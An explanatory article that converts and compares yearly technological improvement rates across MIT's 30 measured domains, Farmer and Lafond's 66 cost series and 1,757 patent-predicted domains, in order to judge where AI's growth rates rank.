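# How AI improvement rates rank among those of other technologies

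## What a yearly improvement rate is and how to convert it

A technology's improvement rate is how fast its performance, or its performance per dollar, rises each year. Over long periods, the rate tends to be steady for any one technology but very different between technologies. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) gives a range of 3 to 65 percent a year for the technologies measured by then. Measurements exist for only a few dozen technologies, so *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patents to predict rates for 1,757 technologies.

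Many growth rates reported for artificial intelligence (AI) are far higher than those typical of other technologies, and people often conclude that AI is improving faster than any earlier technology. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), for instance, compares AI's growth with Moore's law and describes it as "far exceeding the pace of traditional technological advancement". Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only one technology. Finding out whether AI is beyond the historical range or in its upper part requires comparing its rates with all the rates on record, and the answer may depend on which measure of AI is used.

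Six measures are candidates for such a ranking:

- Computing per dollar is the amount of calculation that a dollar's worth of hardware can do.
- Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts.
- Algorithmic efficiency is a matter of how little computation a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance; it doubles when the same result takes half the computation.
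- The price of a fixed capability is what a user pays for a given level of performance, either per completed task or per token (the fragment of text in which language models read and write).
- The task horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. The best-known series is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which this research organisation updates as it tests new models.
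- Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date.

Sources report yearly improvement rates in different units. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the same growth in training compute as 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of around 5 to 10 a year. O'Neill and colleagues use doubling times and percentages. The historical datasets also use percentages, but of a different kind, and the difference is large enough to reverse a ranking.

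### The exponential model

The historical datasets rest on one equation. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, state it in this form, here with a capital Q for performance:

Q(t) = Q0 exp(k(t − t0))

Q0 is performance at a reference date t0, and the constant k is the improvement rate. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

ln Q(t) = ln Q0 + k(t − t0)

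which is the equation of a straight line. If one plots the logarithm of performance against the year, the slope of the line is k. Basnet and Magee define their annual rate in the same way.

The first step is to choose a performance measure. Benson and Magee want one that reflects what the technology is for and includes the factors a buyer weighs, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. They then collect values of it over a range of years and fit the line by regression. They study technology domains, each a set of devices or methods that serve one function using one body of knowledge, so the data points come from many firms and product generations. Singh and colleagues explain that only record-breaking points count toward the long-term rate, so a new product that is worse than an existing one does not lower the line.

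For example, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 (in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). The price fell by a factor of about 2,330 in 57 years. The natural logarithm of 2,330 is 7.75, and dividing that by 57 gives k = 0.136. Watts per dollar therefore rose by about 14.6 percent a year on average and doubled roughly every five years. Two end points are enough for a rough figure, but the result depends on which years are used. Since 1980, the price has fallen by an average of about 10 percent a year, according to the same paper, which is a k of about 0.105.

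Farmer and Lafond write their equation for cost instead of performance, as p = p0 exp(μt). Here μ is negative when a technology improves, because its cost is falling. Performance per dollar is the inverse of the cost of a fixed performance, so k = −μ.

The assumption of a constant k holds up well for the measured technologies. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) reports high-quality fits between the logarithm of performance and time in all 28 domains studied. When performance was fitted against the number of patents instead, fewer than half of the domains reached that standard. However, Farmer and Lafond get better forecasts by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's shock stays in the series. A short record of such a process can stray far from its underlying rate. They also cite long-term studies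 of computers in which the rate of improvement itself increased, so a constant k may be a fair approximation only for periods of about fifty years or less. Any estimate of k, including one for AI, should therefore be given with the period over which it was measured.

### Converting between the units

Once k is known, the other units follow from it:

- factor per year = e^k
- percentage increase per year = 100 × (e^k − 1)
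- percentage fall in cost per year, at fixed performance = 100 × (1 − e^(−k))
- doubling time = 0.693 / k in years, or 8.32 / k in months
- orders of magnitude per year = k / 2.303

In the other direction, k is the natural logarithm of the factor per year, or 0.693 divided by the doubling time in years. Epoch AI's figure of 5 times a year for training compute gives k = ln 5 = 1.61. Dividing 8.32 by 1.61 gives the doubling time of 5.2 months on the dashboard, and dividing 1.61 by 2.303 gives the 0.7 orders of magnitude per year.

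| k | 100 × k | Factor per year | Percentage increase | Percentage fall in cost | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3 | 1.03 | 3 | 3 | 23 years |
| 0.35 | 35 | 1.42 | 42 | 30 | 2.0 years |
| 0.65 | 65 | 1.92 | 92 | 48 | 12.8 months |
| 1.1 | 110 | 3.00 | 200 | 67 | 7.6 months |
| 2.3 | 230 | 9.97 | 897 | 90 | 3.6 months |

The table includes a 100 × k column because the MIT datasets list k in that form, labeled as a percentage. The kind of percentage makes no practical difference for a slow technology such as candles, for which Singh and colleagues predict an improvement of 2.8 percent a year. But at k = 2.3, the same improvement is 230 percent, 897 percent or 90 percent, depending on the column.

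Moore's law is reported at different yearly rates even when the doubling time is the same. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes a doubling every two years as growth of around 35 percent a year, while Farmer and Lafond describe it as about 40 percent. Both are right, because the first figure is the continuous rate k, which is 0.693 (the natural log of 2) divided by 2, or 0.347, and the second is the increase over a year, since the yearly factor is the square root of 2, or 1.41. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, which covers a later version of the patent study, gives the rate for integrated chips as 42 percent in the text and 36.5 percent in a caption. Conversion explains at most part of that gap, since a k of 0.365 corresponds to a yearly increase of 44 percent.

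Falls in cost are easy to misread when given as percentages, because a percentage fall can never pass 100. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed performance milestone has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the milestone. Those are falls of 89 percent and 99.9 percent, which look close, but the values of k are 2.2 and 6.8. *The Price of Progress* gives a range of 5 to 10 times a year, which is a fall of 80 to 90 percent, or k = 1.61 to 2.30.

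### Two figures of 228 percent

The easiest mistake in ranking AI is to compare a percentage increase with a figure that is actually 100 × k.

O'Neill and colleagues start from a doubling time of about seven months for the difficulty of task that AI models can complete, and correctly convert it to growth of "over 200%" a year. There are 12/7, or 1.71, doublings in a year, and 2 to the power 1.71 is 3.28. The difficulty therefore becomes 3.28 times as large each year, which is growth of 228 percent. The corresponding k is 0.693 × 12/7, or 1.19.

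Singh and colleagues report almost the same number, 228.8 percent a year, as the highest of their 1,757 predictions, for the domain of network management, specifically client-server applications. Their method indicates that this percentage is 100 times k, the exponent in the exponential model. The top prediction is therefore k = 2.288, a factor of about 9.9 a year and a doubling every 3.6 months, not the factor of about 3.3 a year that their term "percentage change per annum" suggests. The formula that produces the predictions returns k, and the column that holds the 228.8 has the heading "Estimated K". They also give the standard deviation of the rates as "0.2625 (i.e. 26.25%)", which only makes sense if a percentage is 100 times k.

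| | Seven-month doubling | Top patent-based prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed as, or equivalent to | 228 percent | 228.8 percent |
| Kind of percentage | Percentage increase | 100 × k |
| k | 1.19 | 2.288 |
| Factor per year | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Growth over three years | 35-fold | about 960-fold |

On a common scale, the rate for AI's task horizon is 119, below the 128.6 that Singh and colleagues predict for the system design of liquid-crystal displays. Comparing the two printed percentages directly would make the horizon appear tied with the fastest technology in the patent data. Even the comparison on a common scale assumes the predictions are accurate, but they are inferred from patent citations, and nobody has a performance record that shows client-server software improving tenfold a year.

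The top rate also differs between sources. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2020), a technology policy think tank, misprints it as 288.8 percent and presents it as an ordinary percentage. That would be a factor of 3.9 a year, which is lower than the model predicts even though the misprinted percentage is too high. In the version of the study that MIT News covers, the top rate is 216 percent and belongs to a different domain, systems of dynamic information exchange. That rate is k = 2.16, or a factor of 8.7 a year.

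### Tests for a ranking

Claims that a rate is "unprecedented" are hard to check without knowing what would disprove them, so it helps to define two terms. A rate is in the upper tail of a dataset if it is in the highest tenth of the rates there. It is an outlier if it exceeds the highest rate in the dataset by more than the uncertainty of the two rates.

Improving faster than Moore's law does not guarantee that a technology passes either test. In the patent-based dataset, 201 of the 1,757 domains (11.4 percent) have predicted rates above the 36.5 percent that Singh and colleagues use for integrated chips. The upper tail, the highest tenth, contains about 176 domains, so chips just miss it, and a technology that improves slightly faster than chips could miss it too.

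Whether a technology is an outlier also depends on whether its rate is compared with measured or predicted rates. The highest measured rate is about k = 0.65, so any technology that doubles in less than about 13 months improves faster than all the measured ones. To be an outlier among the predictions, a technology must exceed k = 2.288 by more than a margin for error. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 6 a year (90 percent interval), or k = 1.39 to 1.79. That whole range is more than double the highest measured rate but well below the highest predicted rate.

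There is a further difficulty with that example, since a developer can raise training compute just by spending more money, without any technology getting better. Arithmetic alone cannot settle whether a series of this kind belongs in the ranking. A ranking, or a check on one that someone else has made, should go in this order:

1. Convert every rate to k, along with the interval around it.
2. Choose the dataset, and keep measured rates apart from predicted ones.
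3. Decide whether the AI series is an improvement rate at all, or the growth of an input such as spending.
4. Find the AI rate's place in the dataset and apply the tests for upper tail and outlier.
5. Correct for short records and for selection. A few unusually fast years can inflate a rate, and people are more likely to track a series in the first place if it is rising quickly.

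## Measured rates for dozens of technologies

Most of the measured rates available for comparison with AI come from two collections. Christopher Magee's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured improvement in 30 technology domains, mainly by physical performance. Farmer and Lafond compiled 66 cost series. A few technologies appear in both collections, sometimes with very different rates, and a middling rate in one collection can be near the top of the other.

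### Thirty domains measured by performance

Triulzi and Magee (2020) published the MIT data in full in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*. Benson and Magee had collected 28 of the 30 series by searching scientific articles, magazines and industry reports for long runs of figures from credible sources. Subarna Basnet added permanent magnets. Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017) added corn in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, using yields from several US states and field trials described in patents. The dataset includes only technologies whose performance someone had recorded for a long time, so the 30 are not a random sample.

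The published table gives one performance measure per domain, chosen from a larger set. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, count 71 measures for 27 domains and use the most reliable estimate for each domain.

The group fitted k to record-breaking points only. Where a series was long enough, the group also left out points from before 1976, to match the rates with US patent data that begin in that year. The table below gives the number of points and the years for each full series, so a given k may be based on fewer points. For example, combustion engines have 24 points going back to 1896, but their rate may describe only the last 26 years of the record.

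| Domain | Performance measure | k | Points | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | Data rate × distance per dollar | 0.651 | 13 | 1988–2002 |
| Wireless telecommunication | Data rate | 0.504 | 15 | 1970–2009 |
| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) | Resolution per second per dollar | 0.475 | 6 | 1980–2006 |
| Semiconductor memory | Transistors per chip | 0.432 | 20 | 1959–2007 |
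| 3D printing | Speed × build volume, over layer thickness × machine size × cost | 0.376 | 5 | 1991–2006 |
| Computed tomography (CT) | Resolution over scan time | 0.367 | 13 | 1971–2006 |
| Integrated circuit processors | Transistors per chip | 0.363 | 12 | 1972–2006 |
| LED lighting | Lumens per lamp | 0.362 | 15 | 1972–2009 |
| Electronic computation | Calculations per second | 0.330 | 19 | 1943–2007 |
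| Magnetic storage | Megabits per cubic centimeter | 0.319 | 23 | 1970–2003 |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 0.293 | 7 | 1970–2004 |
| Optical storage | Megabits per cubic centimeter | 0.271 | 15 | 1981–2004 |
| Photolithography | Area per hour, over accuracy | 0.240 | 11 | 1962–1986 |
| Camera sensitivity | Voltage per unit of area | 0.156 | 11 | 1987–2008 |
| Electric power transmission | Power × distance | 0.149 | 10 | 1889–1983 |
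| Capacitors | Energy per kilogram | 0.146 | 9 | 1970–2005 |
| Fuel cells | Kilowatts per dollar | 0.144 | 5 | 1970–1996 |
| Wired telecommunication | Data rate per dollar | 0.143 | 10 | 1858–1983 |
| Passenger aircraft | Passengers × miles per hour | 0.122 | 12 | 1926–1975 |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 0.095 | 35 | 1968–2009 |
| Superconductors | Critical temperature | 0.095 | 7 | 1970–1995 |
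| Wind turbines | Watts per dollar | 0.092 | 8 | 1970–2011 |
| Flywheels | Energy per kilogram | 0.090 | 7 | 1975–2003 |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 0.070 | 13 | 1970–2004 |
| Combustion engines | Watts per kilogram | 0.057 | 24 | 1896–2002 |
| Permanent magnets | Energy per cubic meter | 0.048 | 18 | 1917–2008 |
| Incandescent lighting | Lumen-hours per dollar | 0.045 | 9 | 1883–1990 |
| Milling machines | Horsepower over accuracy | 0.034 | 6 | 1939–2012 |
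| Electric motors | Watts per kilogram | 0.031 | 11 | 1881–1993 |
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 0.012 | 20 | 1996–2015 |

The median rate is about 0.15, or a doubling every 4.7 years. Only three of the series run past 2009, so the data cover older technologies and include almost nothing from the years in which AI grew fast. The rows add up to 389 observations, although Triulzi and Magee give the total as 398.

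Small differences in k are not a sound basis for ranking technologies. 3D printing, CT, processors and LEDs all have k values between 0.362 and 0.376, and the 3D printing series has only five points. A close fit does not make up for a short series. R², the share of the variation in log performance that the straight line accounts for, ranges from 0.73 for superconductors to 0.99 for cameras and fuel cells, but the fuel cell series also has only five points.

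Technologies that handle information improve much faster than those that handle energy. Eight of the domains store, process or transmit data, and their median k is 0.35, the pace of Moore's law. The nine domains that generate, store, convert or transmit energy have a median of 0.09, and none is above 0.149. Wired telecommunication, however, improved at only 0.143, in a record that ends in 1983. MRI, CT, 3D printing, LEDs, genome sequencing and photolithography all improved at 0.24 or more, though they are not information technologies in the narrow sense.

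### Sixty-six series of costs

The second collection grew out of the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues assembled cost and production records for 62 technologies from research articles, government reports and market research. They included every record they could find that used the same unit of product throughout and covered both production and cost (or price) for at least ten consecutive years. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit.

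Nagy and colleagues wanted to find out which formula best predicts costs. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. In Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft production, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The researchers fitted these and other formulas to the data up to some past year, forecast costs for later years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as good.

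The two laws perform alike because production also tends to grow exponentially. Suppose that cost is proportional to exp(−kt) and cumulative production to exp(gt), where g is the growth rate of production. Eliminating t makes cost proportional to production raised to the power −k/g. That is Wright's law with an exponent w = k/g, and therefore

k = w × g

The same k can come from a large saving with each doubling of production or from production that doubles often. With w = 0.5, each doubling cuts the cost by 29 percent. If production grows at 0.2 a year, k is 0.1, but if it grows at 1.0 a year, k is 0.5. A technology could therefore rank high on yearly improvement during an investment boom even if each doubling cuts its cost by no more than it would for a slowly improving technology. The equation does not show whether production drives the fall in cost, since cheaper products also sell more.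 Magee and colleagues conclude that Moore's law describes long-term change better when the data come from many designs, while Wright's law may suit a single design made in one factory.

Nagy and colleagues also challenge a remark by Bill Gates that exponential improvement is rare and that people wrongly expect it because of information technology. In their data, beer and gas pipelines also follow exponential curves, but slower ones. An exponential trend in AI is therefore not evidence that AI is exceptional, and only the rate of its improvement could be.

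Farmer and Lafond took most of their series from this database, added a few others, including DNA sequencing, and removed technologies that were too similar to each other. Their estimate of k is the average yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. In that average all the intermediate years cancel out, which leaves

k = [ln(first cost) − ln(last cost)] / years between them

The table below groups all 66 series by k, to the two decimals that Farmer and Lafond give. A negative k means that costs rose. Farmer and Lafond exclude 13 of the series from their forecasts because the improvement was not statistically significant, but a ranking should start from the full list.

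| k | Chemicals and metals | Other technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | | DNA sequencing |
| 0.58 | | Hard disk drives |
| 0.50 | | Transistors |
| 0.45 | | DRAM (computer memory) |
| 0.36 | | Laser diodes |
| 0.12 | Polyester fiber | |
| 0.10 | Low-density polyethylene, acrylic fiber, titanium sponge, caprolactam, polypropylene, paraxylene | Solar panels |
| 0.09 | High-density polyethylene | |
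| 0.08 | Vinyl chloride, vinyl acetate, low-density polyethylene (second series), phenol, acrylonitrile, methanol, phthalic anhydride | Cars (US) |
| 0.07 | Polyvinyl chloride, styrene, formaldehyde, ammonia, aniline, maleic anhydride | Concentrating solar power, black-and-white televisions |
| 0.06 | Ethanolamine, bisphenol A, polystyrene, ethylene, urea | |
| 0.05 | Cyclohexane, pentaerythritol, benzene | Geothermal electricity, ethanol (Brazil) |
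| 0.04 | Isopropyl alcohol, primary magnesium, titanium dioxide | Wind turbines (Denmark), combined-cycle gas power |
| 0.03 | Sodium chlorate, sorbitol, carbon disulfide | Beer (Japan) |
| 0.02 | Neoprene, primary aluminum, aluminum | Milk (US), corn (US), electric ranges, onshore gas pipelines |
| 0.01 | Sodium, carbon black, hydrofluoric acid, sodium hydrosulfite | Gas ranges, refined cane sugar |
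| 0.00 | Magnesium | Gasoline |
| −0.01 | | Crude oil |
| −0.13 | | Nuclear electricity |

Five series in this set have a k of 0.36 or more. Four of them are hardware and the fifth is DNA sequencing. Polyester fiber is next, far behind at 0.12. The median is about 0.06, so a typical product took more than eleven years to halve in cost.

That median mostly reflects the chemical industry. Farmer and Lafond class 43 of the 66 series as chemicals, including a few metals, and the chemical data come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Low-density polyethylene, aluminum and magnesium each appear twice, despite the removal of similar entries. The other 23 series include ten for energy, four each for hardware, food and consumer goods, and one for genomics.

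No larger set of cost series has clearly replaced this one. Our World in Data's *costs of 66 different technologies over time* (2026) reproduces the same series and still cites a 2015 source for DNA sequencing. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) reports that researchers have tested Moore's and Wright's laws on about 60 technologies.

### Why some technologies improve faster

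One proposed reason the rates differ is that some products have parts that are harder to change independently. If a new engine component adds weight or heat, engineers must redesign the components around it. Many attempted improvements fail because they make the whole product worse.

Basnet and Magee start from an earlier model of this effect by James McNerney and colleagues. Let C be the cost of a product relative to its starting cost, m the number of attempts to improve it, B a constant, and d the average number of components that a change in one component affects, counting itself. Then

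dC/dm = −B C^(d+1)

The solution is C = (1 + dBm)^(−1/d), where d is the number of components each change affects. After many attempts, cost falls roughly as m to the power −1/d. If attempts grow exponentially at rate r, the improvement rate k approaches r/d, so a product in which each change affects three components eventually improves a third as fast as one in which each change affects only one.

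To test the idea, Basnet and Magee needed a measure of interactions that would work for products as different as batteries and CT scanners. They read 60 patents to find words that signal side effects, such as "undesirable" and "prevent", and narrowed 30 candidates to six. They then counted those six words in the patents of 27 domains. Improvement rates correlate with the inverse of the count at 0.56 (p = 0.002). This supports the model but leaves about two thirds of the variation in improvement rates unexplained, and a word count is a rough proxy for engineering difficulty.

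The gap in improvement rates between information and energy technologies fits this account. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who points out that chips process signals at very low power, which lets designers isolate components from one another. Machines that handle large amounts of power need closely matched components to be efficient, and the power causes side effects that designers must contain.

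Scaling with size is the other main explanation. Basnet and Magee's full equation multiplies r/d by a scaling parameter that differs between domains. For example, halving the width and length of a transistor allows four times as many on the same area of a chip. A motor or a turbine blade has no comparable gain from shrinking, because it has to deliver power. Farmer and Lafond also cite work that explains Moore's law by geometric scaling.

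### Different rates for the same technology

Several technologies appear in both collections, which makes it possible to see how much the choice of measure matters.

| Technology | MIT measure | MIT k | Cost series | Cost k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 0.293 | DNA sequencing | 0.84 |
| Magnetic storage | Megabits per cubic centimeter | 0.319 | Hard disk drives | 0.58 |
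| Processors | Transistors per chip | 0.363 | Transistors | 0.50 |
| Semiconductor memory | Transistors per chip | 0.432 | DRAM | 0.45 |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 0.095 | Solar panels | 0.10 |
| Wind turbines | Watts per dollar | 0.092 | Wind turbines (Denmark) | 0.04 |

Solar panels have nearly the same rate in both because both essentially measure watts per dollar. The MIT measure for processors leaves out price. The cost of a transistor is the cost of the chip divided by the number of transistors on it, so k for transistor cost is the growth rate of transistors per chip plus the rate at which the chip's cost falls. If both series covered the same chips and years, the difference between 0.50 and 0.363 would mean that chips were getting cheaper at about 0.14 a year.

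Only nine of the 30 MIT measures include a price. The other 21 are physical quantities, such as energy per kilogram or calculations per second, and a product can improve on one of them while becoming more expensive. AI price series are most comparable to the nine measures that include a price and to the 66 cost series. A measure of AI capability that excludes price is closer to the other 21.

Two rates for the same technology can differ even when both are measured in money, because they cover different years or products. The genome rates cover different periods. For wind, the MIT series runs from 1970 to 2011, while the cost series covers 20 years of Danish turbines. Baselight's repost of the cost data, *farmer lafond 2016*, lists the unit as kroner per kilowatt.

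Switching from pounds to kilograms shifts the line without changing its slope, but uncorrected inflation does change the slope. If prices in general rise by 3 percent a year, k comes out about 0.03 too low. For a bulk chemical with a k of 0.06, that error is half the rate, while for DRAM it hardly matters. Nagy and colleagues use inflation-adjusted costs, but Triulzi and Magee label their units as dollars without giving a base year.

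Quality is a bigger problem for the cost series. A television today is far better than one from the 1950s, but the cost of a set doesn't reflect that. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge the problem but say very little data would remain if they dropped every questionable case. Nagy and colleagues add that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from an early one sold separately. Where quality rose, the cost series understate improvement. The price of a fixed AI capability holds quality constant by design, so ranking it against the price of a television favors AI.

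The collections also treat setbacks differently. The MIT method keeps only record-breaking points, so no domain could have a negative rate. The cost series include the years in which a technology became more expensive, which is why nuclear electricity has a rate of −0.13.

Record-breaking products can also be far ahead of what most buyers get. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied about 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogs. For each capability, such as memory clock speed, they found the threshold for the top 1 percent of products each year and defined the frontier as the highest threshold so far. For the median of the 29 capabilities they examined in detail, only 1.46 percent of products came within 25 percent of the frontier. A rate based on records, like most AI series, tracks the best product on sale,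 and the typical product may improve at a different pace.

They also found that the frontier moves in jumps. In three-year periods that began with a substantial advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79 percent of the total gain. The smooth line behind each k therefore averages over jumps and pauses. Their data cover 204 capabilities, many more than either older collection, but only in electronics, so the data cannot replace a comparison across industries.

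### How the choice of dataset changes a rank

A technology that doubles every two years, with a k of 0.35, would rank ninth of 31 if added to the MIT domains. The same technology would rank sixth of 67 if added to the cost series, which puts it in the highest tenth and so in the upper tail.

| Comparison set | Series | Median k | A new rate enters the highest tenth above | Highest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
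| MIT domains | 30 | 0.15 | 0.475 | 0.651 |
| All cost series | 66 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Cost series without chemicals | 23 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The threshold for the highest tenth of the full cost set is only 0.12, so a product whose cost halves every five and a half years would pass it. The threshold is this low because chemicals fill the lower part of the list. Without them, only two series make up the highest tenth, so the threshold rises to 0.58. Anyone who reports that AI improves faster than 90 percent of technologies should therefore also report which technologies those are, because adding or removing a few dozen plastics and solvents could move the same AI series into or out of the highest tenth.

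The test for an outlier uses only the highest rate in a set, so it depends less on how many slow technologies the set contains. But the highest rate also differs between sets. The figure of about 0.65 used so far is the maximum of the MIT set. Including DNA sequencing, one of the cost series, raises the threshold to 0.84, a doubling in just under ten months. A rate of 0.7 would be above every MIT domain but below DNA sequencing.

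The MIT set is the better default for ranking AI capability, because its domains have explicit performance measures and no single industry dominates it. The cost series are a better match for AI prices, provided that the ranking is also done without the chemicals. For either kind of measure, comparing AI with information technologies alone is a stricter test than comparing it with all technologies. For example, a k of 0.30 is about twice the median of the 30 domains but below the median of the eight that handle data.

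## Rates predicted from patents for 1,757 technologies

Neither collection of measured rates includes any software. The closest domain is electronic computation, which tracks hardware speed, so a ranking that uses only measured rates compares AI with chips, engines and chemicals, but not with databases or network security. Singh and colleagues set out to fill such gaps. They note that the 30 measured domains account for less than 15 percent of US patents, and that hardly anyone has kept long performance records for software or clinical medicine.

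Singh and colleagues predict a technology's improvement rate without using a record of its performance. They sort patents into domains, score how central each domain's patents are in the network of patent citations, and convert the score into a rate with a formula fitted to the 30 measured domains.

### From patent classes to domains

Until 2015, the US patent office classified inventions under two systems. US classes tend to describe what an invention does, and international classes the knowledge behind it, so a group of patents that share a class in both systems is a good candidate for a technology domain. Benson and Magee had used these overlaps to collect patents for one technology at a time, and Singh and colleagues applied the idea to every possible pair of US and international classes.

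The analysis started with 5.08 million patents granted between 1976 and June 2015. Pairing each of the 438 US patent classes with each of the 648 international classes gives 283,824 pairs, and in more than half of them the two classes share no patents. The US class for internal-combustion engines shares 20,575 patents with an international class for piston engines, and those shared patents form a domain.

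Singh and colleagues discard any overlap between two patent classes that is smaller than chance would produce, because clerical errors could account for it. For example, the class for image projectors has 9,282 patents and the class for electrical switchboards has 5,147. If patents fell into the two classes independently, about nine would land in both (9,282 × 5,147 / 5,083,263), but only two do. The researchers also drop overlaps of fewer than 100 patents and assign each patent that falls into several overlaps to the largest one.

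That leaves 1,757 domains, which together hold 97 percent of the patents. In their paper, Singh and colleagues wrote descriptions only for the 50 largest, the 20 fastest and the 20 slowest.

### From citations to a rate

Patents cite older patents, and chains of these citations form paths through the patent system. A patent is central if many of those paths run through it. Raw counts of paths would favor older patents and fields in which inventors cite heavily, so the researchers compare each patent's count with its counts in 1,000 randomized networks. A computer creates these networks by swapping citations between patents while preserving how many citations each patent makes and receives, how old those citations are, and what share stays within a patent class. The researchers then rank each patent against others granted in the same year, which gives a score between 0 and 1. A domain's score,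 X, is the average of its patents' scores three years after they were granted.

In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) compared several patent measures as predictors of improvement rates. They repeatedly fitted a formula to a random half of the 30 measured domains and used it to predict the rates of the other half. Centrality was the most reliable predictor and accounted for 64 percent of the variance in improvement rates.

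Singh and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the link between centrality and improvement rates. A technology may improve faster when it can borrow advances from many others, or a technology that improves quickly may find more uses elsewhere and be cited more as a result. Either would make centrality useful for prediction, but only the first would make it a cause. *Dynamic Structures of Knowledge Production* (2025), a study of hydrogen patents, describes improvement rates as "determined by" the structure of citation networks, but the regression supports only a correlation.

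The researchers have applied for a patent on the method, and the application, *Systems and Methods to Estimate Rate of Improvement for All Technologies* (2024), gives the formula as

k = exp(6.22X − 4.97) × exp(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors in ln k. The regression predicts the logarithm of the rate, so without the second factor the formula would return a median instead of a mean. For computer processors, X is 0.639 in the data of Triulzi and Magee. The first factor is exp(−1.00), or 0.37, and the second is about 1.2, so the predicted k is about 0.45, compared with a measured 0.363.

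Because centrality, X, is in the exponent, each additional 0.1 multiplies the predicted rate by almost 1.9.

### Slow technologies and fast software

Most of the predicted rates are low.

| Predicted rate (100 × k) | Domains | Share of all domains |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 134 | 7.6 percent |
| Below 12.5 | More than 1,054 | More than 60 percent |
| Below 25 | About 1,453 | 82.7 percent |
| Above 36.5 (integrated circuits) | 201 | 11.4 percent |
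| 142 or higher | 20 | 1.1 percent |

The mean is 19 percent, but a few very fast domains raise it far above the typical rate. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021), a post on an economics blog, quotes a Wall Street Journal article that describes robotics, at 18.5 percent, as slightly slower than average. That is correct for the mean, but more than 60 percent of the domains improve more slowly than robotics. The counts in the table are therefore a better comparison for an AI rate than the mean is.

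The measured domains improve faster as a group. Six of the 30, or 20 percent, have a k above 0.365, compared with 11.4 percent of the predictions. This may be because people keep better records of technologies that improve quickly, but it may also reflect errors in the predictions.

The slowest domains include candles, clothes hangers, trailer hitches, hammocks and mechanical hair removal, which is last at 1.9 percent. Singh and colleagues describe all 20 of the fastest domains as software-related, and ten of them are below.

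| Domain | Patents | 100 × k | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network management for client-server applications | 64,666 | 228.8 | 9.9 |
| Dynamic information exchange | 1,834 | 213.9 | 8.5 |
| Security of company networks | 1,870 | 202.5 | 7.6 |
| Data encryption | 7,436 | 193.4 | 6.9 |
| Content delivery in video distribution | 5,581 | 193.2 | 6.9 |
| Data management, including databases | 53,644 | 178.1 | 5.9 |
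| Engine-control software | 287 | 175.9 | 5.8 |
| Software delivery over the internet | 12,388 | 165.7 | 5.2 |
| Prepayment for services | 671 | 147.2 | 4.4 |
| Graphical user interfaces | 20,979 | 142.1 | 4.1 |

Of the 174 domains in computers and communications, 106 have predicted rates above that of integrated circuits. A technology that improves at the pace of Moore's law therefore ranks near the top tenth of all domains but in the slower half of computing. A comparison of AI with these predictions is more informative if it gives AI's rank both among all domains and within computing.

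The number of patents in a domain explains only about 2 percent of the variation in predicted rates. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that research effort matters less than advances borrowed from elsewhere. This evidence is limited because the centrality scores already adjust for the number of patents in a class, and the rates are themselves predictions. It does not establish that heavy investment in AI has no effect on its rate of improvement.

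A ranking also should not rely on the curve that Singh and colleagues fit to the distribution. It is a log-normal curve with a shape of 0.9424, a location of 0.018 and a scale of 0.1014, so the share of domains above a given k is

1 − Φ( ln[(k − 0.018) / 0.1014] / 0.9424 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For k = 0.365, this gives 168 domains, while the list contains 201. For k = 1.42, it gives about five, while the list contains 20. A technology ranked 21st by count would rank about sixth by the curve. The reason is probably the shape of the centrality scores, which fit best to a curve with an exponential upper tail. Raising e to a multiple of such scores produces a heavier tail than a log-normal curve allows.

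### Differences from the published version

The figures above come from the 2020 preprint. *Research Policy* published the study in 2021, with "predictions" instead of "estimates" in the title. The distribution stayed broadly the same. The published average is also about 19 percent, and MIT News reports that over 80 percent of the technologies have rates below 25 percent.

Dynamic information exchange moved from second to first on the list, at 216 percent, so client-server network management must have fallen from 228.8 percent to 216 percent or lower. The highest rate in the later patent application is 230 percent.

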